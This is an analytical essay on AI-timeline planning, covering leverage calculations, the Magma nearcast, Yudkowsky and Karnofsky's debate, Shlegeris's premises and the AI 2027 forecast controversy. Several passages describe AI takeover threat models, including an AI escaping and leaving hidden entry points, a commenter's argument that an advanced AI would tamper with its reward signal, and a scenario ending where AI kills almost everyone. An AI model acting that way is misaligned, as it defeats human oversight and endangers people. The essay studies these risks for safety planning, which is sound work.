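- **By the end of 2035.** AI at the 2026 level has had about a decade to spread through the economy. An American project probably still leads, but today's leading companies may have lost their position, and China has a substantial chance of being ahead. Takeoff is probably slower.
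- **By the end of 2045.** China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. The people who now work on AI safety have had almost 20 more years to learn and to gather resources, and takeoff is probably slower still.

The 2027 scenario is close to a nearcast, so the comparison directly tests whether nearcasts examine the worlds where effort counts most.

MacAskill and Taylor's main point was that most arguments about leverage leave something out. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows would be good. If *P* is the chance of avoiding takeover and *K* is the value of the future without one, Forethought writes the good that an action does on a given timeline as

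(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

where 0 marks the situation without the action and 1 the situation with it. The first term is the gain from making takeover less likely. The second is the gain from improving the futures in which humanity avoids takeover.

To estimate *K*, they asked how likely the future was to be close to the best possible if there was no takeover. In their model, four things have to go right. Each estimate below assumes that everything in the rows above it has gone well. Taylor's figure comes before MacAskill's.

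| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough power goes to people whose values are good enough to build on | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well on their values and bargain well with those who disagree | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
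| Product | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

Both of them rated 2035 highest. Taylor's reasoning about the first row shows why the middle date does well. By her estimates, the danger from a fast takeoff shrinks with time while the danger from an authoritarian lead grows. She thought that in 2027 the United States would probably gain a decisive lead over every other country, and that a fast takeoff would then leave a 22% risk of a small group seizing power there. She put that risk at 10% in 2035. She put China's chance of gaining the decisive lead at 10% in 2027, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045, and thought extreme concentration of power was about 50% likely if China gained it.

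The note concluded that the future is worth about 30% to 50% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one, and 55% to 90% more than on the 2045 one. The 90% figure is probably too high. It uses 0.14 for Taylor's 2045 estimate, but her four figures multiply to 0.157, which would lower it to about 75%. This doesn't affect the comparison between 2027 and 2035.

Taylor's estimates of the future's value are about four times MacAskill's, mainly because MacAskill doubted that people with good enough values would have power. This difference hardly affects leverage, which depends on the ratio between the estimates for different dates.

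A researcher who can cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline therefore has to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline to do as much good. MacAskill and Taylor thought that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately plausibly meet this condition. On a short timeline, the field lacks skilled people, and those it has can contribute more because fewer others will have time to join them.

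They thought funders were in the opposite position. It is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years, because new organisations need time to grow and new researchers need time to learn. Money can also grow before it is spent. The community of people who fund and do this work has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year, and eight years at those rates would multiply its resources by between two and six. A slower takeoff might also give funders a long period in which they could pay for AI systems to do safety research on a scale they could never reach by hiring people.

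Under the break-even rule, two people who agree about when AI will arrive can still have reason to plan for different dates. Suppose the only possibilities are 2027 and 2035. A researcher could cut the risk by three points on the 2027 timeline or by one on the 2035 timeline. Adjusting for the value of the future lowers *L* from 3 to between 1.9 and 2.3, so the researcher should work on 2027 if its probability is above 30% to 34%. A funder could cut the risk by one point on the 2027 timeline or by two on the 2035 timeline. The same adjustment puts *L* below 0.4, so the funder should wait unless the probability of 2027 is above roughly 72% to 75%. If both think 2027 is 50% likely, the researcher should use the nearcast and the funder should plan for 2035.

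Center on Long-Term Risk's earlier paper *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* instead argues that funders should probably spend more now, and that strategies that work in a wide variety of worlds also call for faster spending. It concedes that its model handles research by outsiders poorly, which matters most to people with longer timelines.

The case for focusing on later dates is clearer for work that improves the future without reducing the risk of takeover. MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommended that people doing this work focus on timelines like 2045, because humanity is more likely to avoid takeover in those worlds and benefit from the improvement. This was the counterargument Greenblatt had most sympathy for. He didn't think it succeeded, but he was very unsure.

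The exact percentages are not very reliable. The two authors said that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have led them to rate the short timeline highest. Their more robust result is that *L* has several parts, and that an advantage in reducing risk can shrink once the value of that reduction is considered.

### Levin's weighted distribution

The break-even rule sorts worlds into two groups, but a career or a grant programme can extend over several periods, so Levin's method gives each period its own weight. He also asks when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out, rather than the usual question of when AI will reach some level of ability. Some of those decisions may come before AI reaches that level, and many may come after.

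Levin took his starting shares from a conversation with Greenblatt, who endorsed roughly the figures in the second column below. These shares are weighted later than Greenblatt's timeline for AI's abilities. He gave about a 25% chance of full automation of AI research by September 2028, but placed only 15% of the decisions' importance before 2029. Levin then multiplied each share by an estimate of leverage and rescaled the results to sum to 100%.

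| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Product | Share after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |
| Total | 100% | | 103.3 | 100% |

Before weighting, the period after 2036 has the largest share and the period before 2029 has the smallest. Weighting reverses this order.

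This weighting can change a decision even when beliefs about dates stay the same. Levin's example is a person considering a two-year master's degree in public policy, starting in January 2027. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year afterwards, with the benefit ending after 2036. On the unweighted shares, going straight to work gives 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points of importance by then. Taking the degree misses the first period but gives slightly more, 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. On the weighted shares, going straight to work gives 44 + 24 + 19 = 87, while the degree gives only about 60.

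The result depends heavily on the multipliers, which are the weakest part of the calculation. Levin adapted them from the median answers to a somewhat different question in an internal 2024 survey at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and wrote that they were quite possibly "totally wrong". With milder multipliers of 1.5 and 2/3 instead of 3 and 1/3, the period before 2029 would get only 24% and the period after 2036 would again have the largest share, at 28%. The method can still show which disagreements matter, because two people can compare their first columns and their multipliers separately.

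### Inferring belief from emphasis

Levin's first column measures importance, but the arithmetic would be the same if it gave probabilities. A planner could think there was a 15% chance that AI would arrive before 2029 and still devote 44% of their effort to that possibility. An observer who inferred the planner's probability from that effort would overestimate it by a factor of almost three.

The same holds for the funder who controls all the effort and faces logarithmic returns. If that funder divides a budget equally between early and late arrival, the implied chance of early arrival is 50% when *L* is 1, 25% when *L* is 3 and 10% when *L* is 9. Nobody can tell from the budget alone which of these the funder believes. Kokotajlo considered the same gap between plans and beliefs in 2020, when he wondered whether he should be more inclined "to act as if timelines are short" because effort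 might count for more if they were, regardless of how likely that was.

However, observers often infer what researchers believe from what they work on. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt argued for more work on scenarios in which AI arrives early, but warned that too much of it might communicate confidence that AI was coming soon. He also said that people who dislike looking foolish may avoid such work even when its expected benefit justifies it. If a researcher correctly gives early AI a 1% chance and it doesn't come, the work will probably look in hindsight as though it never had any chance of being useful.

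The critics' objection is therefore partly right. A funder who uses a nearcast to direct money can't reasonably refuse to discuss probabilities, because the decision implies that *p* × *L* is large enough. Someone who gives early arrival a 1% chance and still spends the next unit of effort preparing for it is committed to an *L* of at least 99, unless the work also helps if AI arrives later or has some other benefit. Critics can ask for the reasons behind that figure. But a decision that needs a 10% or 25% chance of early arrival is not a prediction that AI will arrive early. Calling it a disguised prediction confuses the minimum probability that justifies a plan with what the planner expects to happen.

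By late 2026, many researchers expected what nearcasts had only assumed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that 2027 would probably bring AI that a company would choose over the best human research team, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development. Lifland had expected a much later date when he worked on the Magma scenario in 2022. Others still expected a longer wait. Ord told Wiblin (2026) in July that his median date for transformative AI was 2038. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2050 for AI that beats top experts at 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact over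 the previous nine months. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that both AI experts and exceptionally skilled general forecasters had underestimated the pace of progress over the past 18 months. For a planner who now gives early arrival a two-thirds chance, any *L* above 0.5 justifies using a nearcast, so the case for it hardly needs the argument from leverage. Such a planner expects what the nearcast assumes, though a late arrival would still count against the forecast and not the advice.

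## The view that nearcasts favour worlds where current methods nearly suffice

Someone who is sure that transformative AI will arrive soon can still doubt a nearcast's other premises. In Karnofsky's scenario, the leading company can delay and wants to use the time well. On this view, analysts choose premises like these because they leave useful work to do. If so, the advice may fit only worlds where current methods nearly work.

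### Magma's advantages

Magma's most obvious advantage is that it can safely delay for 6 to 24 months. Karnofsky also wrote mainly about what a careful and competent company could do with that time, such as searching for inputs that make its systems misbehave, having AI systems check one another and continually looking for weaknesses in its own security. He thought Magma might benefit a lot from continuing this work well past the point where making a useful product would easily justify it.

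He acknowledged that much depends on this care, calling the outlook "very bad if Magma is incautious". He imagined an incautious company penalising bad behaviour until it stops, investigating no further, and spending little on security because its systems don't seem dangerous yet. One of those systems might escape early and leave hidden entry points for more advanced systems to use later. He worried that a single careless company could make success very difficult, so Magma's rivals need to be careful too. But he also thought that a few serious accidents, short of a global catastrophe, might make companies and regulators much more cautious.

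Karnofsky's analysis of deployment assumes even more favourable conditions. It adds an imaginary International AI Agency, which tracks AI projects and acts against dangerous ones. The agency has attracted leading experts, and governments generally think they should follow its advice. The agency and Magma both do what they can to bring about a good future for humanity, and each trusts that the other does too. Karnofsky called this a "relatively rosy setup" and chose it because it brought out many possible strategies. He added that in reality the two might distrust each other.

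Other premises of the scenario make the task harder, including the fast takeoff, the opaque models and the danger that Cotra described in Magma's training method. The objection is therefore that nearcasts assume a hard technical problem but also assume that the people facing it have the time, motive and skill to work on it.

### How plausible premises multiply

Several premises can each be plausible and still be unlikely to all be true. The probabilities below are invented and are conditional on transformative AI arriving soon and from current methods. Karnofsky expected the last premise in the table to hold by default, though he did not assume it, and he thought the outlook would be very bad without it.

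| Premise | Chance on its own | Chance if the rows above hold |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company can safely delay for 6 to 24 months | 50% | 50% |
| Its leaders use the delay for safety | 50% | 70% |
| Its staff apply the known techniques competently | 50% | 80% |
| Its AI systems do not become far more capable than their supervisors | 60% | 70% |
| Product | 7.5% | 19.6% |

The last column gives the correct answer. Each of its four premises is at least 50% likely, but the chance that all four hold is only about one in five.

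Multiplying the middle column is a mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, described it as part of the "multiple-stage fallacy". *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes his explanation that each stage needs a probability conditional on every earlier stage having succeeded. Yudkowsky's example was the election analyst Nate Silver, who had listed six things that Donald Trump needed to do to win the Republican nomination. To estimate a late stage properly, Silver had to imagine that Trump had already got through the earlier ones and consider what that would reveal about Trump.

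Magma's advantages make one another more likely in the same way. If it can delay because its rivals are about as cautious as it is, concern about safety is probably widespread and its own leaders probably share it. A company that delays for safety is also likely to hire people who know how to use the time, and to make its systems more capable in small steps so that their supervisors can keep up.

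Even with conditional probabilities, the number of stages can distort the answer. An analyst who won't give any stage more than 80% will put a ten-stage success at no more than 11%, however likely it really is. Conversely, an analyst who slightly overestimates each danger on a long list can greatly overestimate the total risk. Ten independent ways for Magma to fail, at 10% each, give a 65% chance of at least one failure. Karnofsky suspected that people disagree about alignment partly because some think many things must go wrong to cause a disaster, while others think many things must go right to prevent one. He didn't think either picture was clearly correct.

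A low joint probability is not much of an objection on its own, because any detailed scenario is unlikely. A world in which Magma has no time, careless leaders and incompetent engineers is also a conjunction. The low figure matters when people spend money or time on advice that works only if all the premises hold. If a planner gives early arrival a 50% chance and accepts the last column of the table, the chance of a world like Magma's is about 10%. Under the break-even rule, work that helps only in such worlds needs a leverage of 9, compared with 1 for work that helps in all early worlds.

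### Yudkowsky's warning

In an essay published on 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky argued against basing plans on convenient but improbable assumptions. Much of his argument applies to nearcasts, although Karnofsky didn't propose nearcasting until four months later.

Yudkowsky believed that humanity was almost certain to fail at alignment and suggested that people aim to "die with dignity" instead. They would still try to improve humanity's chances, because he measured dignity by its log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, and each doubling of the odds adds one unit of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% earns about as much dignity as raising it from 33% to 50%, because both roughly double the odds. People who think the situation is nearly hopeless therefore still have something to work towards.

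An imaginary questioner in the essay has a clever scheme for saving the world that is almost certainly doomed. The questioner wants to act as if it will work, because everyone is dead anyway if it doesn't, and argues that all the expected value lies in worlds where the scheme is feasible. Yudkowsky rejected this for several reasons:

- People rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Each time they meet an unpleasant fact, they decide that they may as well assume it is false, and most of them don't keep count. Five such assumptions with an even chance each leave a 3% chance that all of them are true. If expected value ever justified staking everything on an improbable assumption, he wrote, people could make "exactly one of them, ever".
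- He thought that people in the worlds that survive would look different. They would face how bad things were until something unexpectedly went better than their models predicted, and they would then be in a position to take advantage of it. Someone who has bet on one particular miracle is badly placed to use another.
- First impressions of a plan are far too generous in a field this difficult. He guessed that a scheme that seems certain to work might have a 50% chance in practice, and that one that seems to have a 40% chance has none.
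- Desperate schemes take resources from work aimed at the world people actually expect, and their inventors tend to dismiss objections by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise.

The first of these reasons applies to nearcasts even for people who don't share Yudkowsky's pessimism. Magma's delay looks a lot like the kind of assumption he described, since without it the company would have little to decide. The main difference is that Karnofsky told readers what his assumptions were, whereas Yudkowsky was worried about people who lose track of theirs. Listing the assumptions only helps if someone then asks how likely they are to all be true, and Karnofsky does not seem to have published an estimate.

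The claim about 40% plans is harder to accept. It depends on Yudkowsky's view that alignment is like rocket design or computer security, only worse, with many hidden ways for a plan to fail. Someone who thinks alignment might be fairly easy has no reason to discount plans so steeply.

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* grants, for the sake of argument, that humanity is probably doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. It still rejects Yudkowsky's framing, partly because that framing seemed demotivating. In card games, a losing player's outs are the cards that could still win, and playing to them means choosing moves that work if one of those cards turns up. Preparing for Magma's situation is similar, since time and care might allow current methods to succeed.

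A commenter replied that this is good advice only for players who know all their outs. If one of the outs is that the next few turns will be less damaging than the player fears, generally sound moves are better than gambling on a particular card. This is a good reply, because nobody has a complete list of the ways AI development could go well. It is a reason to prefer measures that would help in many worlds, such as better computer security, over measures that only a company like Magma could use.

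### Karnofsky's "success without dignity"

Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky in 2023. Karnofsky had already written two stories in which humanity avoids catastrophe, and he acknowledged that both depended on a leading company and a monitoring organisation "making lots of good choices". In his reply, he dropped that assumption and imagined a future in which the communities working on existential risk from misaligned AI gain no more members or influence and make no surprising discoveries. He still gave humanity more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover, an outcome he called "success without dignity".

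In this future, companies first have to make roughly human-level AI safe. Karnofsky thought this could be extremely hard or easy. A model that has learned from a vast amount of human writing may already have the ordinary concept of doing what its supervisor hopes for. A little more training might then be enough to make it act that way. Companies would also have commercial reasons, such as avoiding lawsuits, to reward their systems accurately and test them hard.

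Safe systems would then have to keep dangerous ones rare. Karnofsky saw several ways this could happen. Researchers might find a cheap alignment method that also works on more advanced AI, or demonstrate the danger clearly enough for governments to act. AI systems might also become so good at finding and fixing security holes that defenders gain an advantage over attackers.

He expected society to handle this badly. But he thought most successful human projects look terrible up close, and gave the eradication of smallpox as an example. Precautions with serious flaws may still prevent harm.

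Karnofsky also listed three common arguments for expecting failure, and thought each was less than 50% likely to be right:

- AI systems might quickly become much more powerful than their supervisors.
- It might be very hard to build human-level AI that doesn't have ambitious goals of its own.
- A few misaligned systems might be able to cause a catastrophe even if safe systems greatly outnumber them.

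These estimates are less optimistic than they look. If each of the three arguments for failure has a 40% chance of being right and they are independent, the chance that none is right is 22%. At 50% each, it is 12.5%. Someone could therefore agree with Karnofsky that the chance of success is above 10% while believing that at least one of the arguments is probably correct. The calculation is rough, since the arguments may be related, one correct argument might not be fatal, and other things could go wrong. But it does show that his claim is modest, and he himself described it as another way of saying that AI takeover, "a pretty specific event", is not certain.

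One commenter objected to treating luck as the default, arguing that people who introduce revolutionary technologies have almost never shown much foresight about the long-term effects. The commenter cited social media and the food industry's role in obesity, and thought a good future would require humanity to solve enormous coordination problems, which luck is unlikely to do. This is a better argument against expecting a good future overall than against Karnofsky's narrower claim about takeover, because a society can manage a technology badly without losing control to it. The commenter also thought that arguments about the difficulty of alignment and the speed of takeoff should count for far more than such historical comparisons.

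Another commenter questioned whether AI would settle on the intended goal. A sufficiently advanced system might think its rewards are more likely to reflect what the supervisor wants than only the physical signal that records them. But if it plans far ahead and can test the second possibility with little effort, it has reason to tamper with the signal in case the second is true. The commenter accepted that in some settings, such as chess, the intended goal might be so much simpler that the system wouldn't bother. If this argument is right, companies can't assume that AI will adopt the intended goal just because that goal is more natural.

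A reader of a related piece by Karnofsky worried that safe human-level AI might accelerate the development of more powerful AI more than it accelerates safety research. Karnofsky had already granted that it would accelerate both. He replied that safety research doesn't have to keep pace for long, because a single decisive alignment method or demonstration of danger could be enough.

Karnofsky's argument shows that planners can stop assuming careful, competent actors without concluding that survival is hopeless. But it relies instead on another favourable possibility, that human-level AI is fairly easy to align. His disagreement with Yudkowsky matters because effort shifts a probability most when it is near 50%. If Karnofsky is right, ordinary improvements in security or regulation are well worth making, but if survival is nearly hopeless, it makes more sense to focus on gaining time and finding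 people with exceptional new ideas. Karnofsky suspected that some people preferred the more hopeless view because it let them avoid unpleasant work on reputation and public relations.

### Shlegeris's four restrictions

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris examined his own premises in a 2023 talk at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco. He used a version of the Magma scenario in which the company has some resources to spare for safety, but a large risk of catastrophe from other developers' AI if it never uses its own. After describing what the company might do, he listed four ways in which he had narrowed the question in order to choose his research:

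| What he assumed | What might be true instead | His view of the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company ends up in Magma's situation | The situation never arises, or something else matters more | He felt good about it |
| The company handles alignment sensibly | It doesn't care about alignment, and persuading it to do so might be more useful | He did not feel good about it |
| Its alignment plan resembles the one in his talk | Its plan is very different | He felt pretty good about it |
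| He should help by doing technical research now | He should do something else | He was unsure |

Shlegeris could easily imagine companies taking almost no precautions, in which case better techniques would make little difference because nobody would use them. He said it was "very plausible" that he was making a terrible mistake by assuming otherwise. He kept the assumption partly because technical work suited him. That is reasonable for one researcher, since others can work on persuading companies. It becomes a problem if most researchers do the same, because few people would be preparing for careless companies.

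He also guessed that thinking about the future situation had made his previous year's research perhaps twice as good, and certainly not vastly better. He thought the results would probably have been about as good if he had simply decided that it would be useful to know what happens inside neural networks, and then done good science. This weakens the case for using detailed nearcasts to choose research. It also limits the damage from unrealistic premises, because premises that hardly affect the choice of research can't make it much worse.

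Shlegeris later added a preface saying that his attitude in the talk now seemed "way too blasé". He estimated a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover if companies followed this kind of plan and deployed transformative AI within ten years. He considered it totally unacceptable for companies to impose such a risk on the world, and wrote that the plan made sense only in dire circumstances that were already a massive failure of coordination.

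He gave three reasons for his mistake. His estimate of the risk had once been much higher, so 10% to 20% felt low. He spent a lot of time arguing with people who were more pessimistic, and had grown used to defending the plan's chances. He also saw his job as helping developers make the best of their situation, and left it to others to prevent that situation. He realised his error mostly by talking to Greenblatt and to Beth Barnes, who was developing safety standards that a plan like this probably could not meet.

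This suggests that an unfavourable premise can also make current methods look better than they are. If someone else will deploy dangerous AI whenever Magma waits, a plan with a 15% risk of takeover may be the best available, and it is easy to start thinking of it as good. Without that premise, the plan can be compared with other options. Shlegeris had become more hopeful that people worried about takeover could aim for coordination that brought the overall risk down to about 1%, instead of settling for about 10%. For example, developers could automate research over a decade instead of a year, and wait for much better arguments that their systems were safe. He still thought companies would probably do something even riskier than his plan, so he also wanted to make sure they did at least as well as the plan.

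The 10% to 20% figure depends on companies following the plan, which was the part he had felt uneasy about. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they follow it, and the risk of takeover is 15% if they do and 40% if they don't. The overall risk is then 27.5%. Of that, 20 percentage points come from the case in which they don't follow the plan, so an analyst who considered only companies that do would miss most of the risk.

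### Varying the premises

Defenders of nearcasts can reply that the premises are stated openly, so anyone who dislikes them can change them. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, did this with political will and the amount of time it buys:

- Under Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about 10 years of heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff.
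- Under Plan B, the US government secures 1 to 3 years.
- Under Plan C, the leading AI company has only its own lead of 2 to 9 months.
- Under Plan D, hardly anyone in authority cares, and a small team inside the company works on safety with limited computing power.

Magma's 6 to 24 months would overlap with Plans B and C. Comparing the plans shows which advice depends on the delay. A year of careful testing might fit Plan B, but Plan C would leave no time for it. Plan D covers the kind of company that Shlegeris was uneasy about leaving out.

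Analysts can also start by assuming failure. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) considers different ways AI could have gone badly wrong by 2030, partly because measures that help in one scenario can do harm in another. For example, restricting access to the most powerful models may reduce some risks, but it can also concentrate power. This approach avoids assuming success, though it still depends on which failures the analyst thinks of.

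In his first piece on nearcasting, Karnofsky said he planned to discuss how reality might diverge from his scenario, including how things would look if transformative AI took longer or was less likely to come from current techniques. He does not seem to have published a systematic analysis of this kind. He did relax some other assumptions. One of his success stories has a fairly gradual takeoff, and his reply to Yudkowsky drops the assumptions of a careful company and an influential safety community. But he left out the later date and the different methods, which matter most to anyone who wants to use his advice in a world that no longer resembles 2022. The reply that premises can be varied is therefore correct, but other people mostly had to do that work.

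Another reply is that nearcasts often reach grim conclusions, so they can't be wishful thinking. Cotra did reach a grim conclusion, but she assumed a race and only basic precautions. Her work shows that a nearcast can have unfavourable premises, without showing that favourable ones are harmless. Lifland's estimate is more relevant, because he gave Magma only a 25% chance of avoiding catastrophe even with its delay and caution. A grim conclusion from favourable premises is especially worrying, since a company with less time and care would presumably do worse. A hopeful conclusion from the same premises is much less informative, because it gives little reason to expect success from a company with two months and no interest in safety.

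## The view that a dated scenario works as a forecast: the case of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to predict what would happen, not a nearcast in Karnofsky's sense, which assumes an early date in order to work out what people should do about it. On the scenario's website, Kokotajlo and colleagues called it their best guess, said it was not a recommendation and wrote, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." The scenario matters here because it led to the best-documented dispute over what a dated story commits its authors to. Kokotajlo and colleagues also published their own timelines, so anyone can compare what they believed with what readers thought they believed.

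The story begins in mid-2025 and follows OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company. By early 2027 its AI systems can do almost all of its programming, and China steals a copy of the best one. The systems then speed up AI research so much that, by about the end of the year, they far surpass the best humans at every cognitive task. When staff find signs that the systems are misaligned, a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, and AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer kind of AI and humanity survives.

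The authors were more confident about some parts of the scenario than others. Lifland, one of the five, said in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that they had tried to choose what they thought most likely on the main points, including the date, whether the AI would be misaligned and how far governments would get involved. They included many of the details because a concrete story needs them. He thought they had given the AI's particular goals perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

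The AI Futures Project also runs a role-playing exercise based on the story. According to its *About Us* page, the exercise starts in April 2027 because that is the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". After that, the authors expected major governments to consider extreme measures.

The slowdown ending is closer to a conditional analysis. Lifland said he and his coauthors wrote it partly to show what success would look like if it happened, and partly because a single ending might have made them seem more confident than they were. They tried for a while to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving alignment in two or three months, but they couldn't find political assumptions that seemed realistic. AI 2027 therefore contains both conditional analysis and forecasting. But its date was one of the main points, and they meant it as a forecast.

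### How the authors chose 2027

Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author. Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) had been 2027 since December 2022, and the story used that date. He thought AI was already very good at short tasks and mainly needed training to do long ones. He also relied on a crude early version of a timelines model that the group later published.

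By February 2025, two months before publication, Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028. The group considered setting the story about a year later, but that would have taken a lot of work and, in Kokotajlo's view, wouldn't really have changed the story's implications. They kept 2027, which was now his modal year rather than his median. He mentioned the change in a footnote, in posts and in a press interview, and later wrote that he hadn't expected people to make such a big deal of it.

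Lifland's median was 2038 when he started drafting and 2031 when the story came out. He accepted the scenario's earlier date because the group wanted it to represent Kokotajlo's view, and he thought giving one person the final say was better than design by committee. He also gave some weight to warning people that things could change very soon, though he wasn't sure this had affected his decision. In hindsight, he thought pushing for a date between his own and Kokotajlo's would probably have been reasonable.

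Kokotajlo also said they would have rewritten the story if their modelling had convinced them that 2027 was implausible. Evidence against early arrival would therefore have counted against AI 2027 by their own standard, which is an important difference from the Magma scenario.

A close reader in April 2025 could have found most of the authors' doubts about the date. In the website's first footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their medians were somewhat later than the dates in the story, which depicted "something like our mode". In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the story in a livelier style, suggested thinking of it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that there was about a one in five chance of things moving at least that quickly.

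The supporting research gave ranges too. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* concerns an AI system that could supply a company with 30 times as many programmers as it has human research engineers, each working 30 times as fast. OpenBrain has such a system by April 2027. The forecasts for the real world were later:

| Forecaster | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
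| Nikola Jurkovic, his co-author | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Three outside professional forecasters, combined | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

An 80% interval normally leaves a 10% chance on each side, so the outside forecasters saw only about a 10% chance that events would move at least as fast as in the scenario.

### How the authors' timelines have moved

The AI Futures Project has published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI, which it defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last two rows below come from later updates. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), both medians moved earlier by about a year and a half. Kokotajlo's median was November 2028 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which came out in August. Lifland's August figure is an estimate based on his remark to a reader that the gap between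 the two medians had stayed about the same.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Early to mid-2022 | 2029 | About 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | No new figure |
| January 2024 (drafting begins) | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
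| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2028 | About late 2032 |

After publication, both men moved their medians later and then earlier again. If a year given without a month means the middle of that year, as it does in the project's graph, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026. By August 2026 it was only about five months later than at publication.

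His modal year moved even less. According to a reader who compared the forecasts on the AI Futures Project's site, it stayed at 2027 until the August update moved it to 2028. The same update lowered his chance of AGI by the end of 2027 from 25% to 23%.

These dates depend heavily on judgement. One of the August methods predicts when a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers at leading companies twice as fast, that the part of this multiple above 1 was doubling every five months, and that companies would reach that preference at a multiple of about 20. For the part above 1 to grow from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028. But if the current multiple is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly a lower bound, the growth takes about 8.9 doublings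 and the date moves to spring 2030.

### What the critics objected to

The most detailed technical criticism came from a computational physicist who examined the code behind the timelines forecast. The forecast relied partly on AI's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete reliably, measured by how long they take a person. In one version of the model, the time horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time for *n* doublings, in months, is then

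45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

Ten doublings take 29 months, 20 take 40 months and 40 take 44 months. The total never exceeds 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon by then, whatever its starting point. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting point in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 billionths of a second. The most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

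The critic granted that such a curve could be a reasonable approximation over a short period, but thought the authors had given very little evidence for this one. They had also treated the 10% figure as certain, although it strongly affected the result.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid the critic $500, agreed to correct several mistakes and maintained that superhuman programming by 2027 was a serious possibility. They first said the criticism would not change their overall median much, then added that it plausibly might. By July 2025, Lifland's median for AGI had moved from 2031 to 2033, which he said was partly due to corrections to the model.

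The criticism damaged the published model more than the AI 2027 team's reasons for choosing 2027, because they had chosen the date before they finished the model. Lifland told AXRP that the timelines supplement was mainly an explanation of their reasoning. But this is also a problem for how they presented the scenario, since readers who trusted the date because it seemed to come from a simulation were relying on something that had played only a small part in choosing it.

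Another critic similarly argued that the document's charts, citations and long technical appendices made it look far more reliable than a collection of guesses. The critic thought it had enough disclaimers and that adding more wouldn't help, since most people would never read that far. The critic also worried that when 2028 came and nothing had happened, the public would dismiss AI safety much as it dismissed the predicted 2012 apocalypse in 2013.

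Lifland called the worry about 2028 very reasonable and said the group probably should have made its uncertainty about timelines clearer in the initial release, or taken the time to move the story to a later date, for example once Kokotajlo's median had changed. He also agreed that the timelines and takeoff forecasts should have had a stronger warning about how much guesswork they involved. He still thought the forecasts were among the best available, and that people had to base their expectations on something when good data didn't exist. The preface to the printed version does include the statement that "much of this is guesswork", but the same sentence opens with the weaker concession that the authors won't be right about everything.

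### Is the most likely year a fair choice?

A third critic thought the choice of year was disingenuous. With medians of 2028 and 2031, the critic argued, the authors could have set the story in 2029 or 2030, which would also have kept it relevant for longer. Lifland replied that using the mode seemed fine to him as long as it fell between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors were open about it.

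By that standard, the choice was acceptable. AI 2027 stated in its first footnote that it used something like the mode, and by Alexander's description the story fell at about the edge of the fastest fifth of outcomes. But many more people saw the year in the title than the explanation in the footnote.

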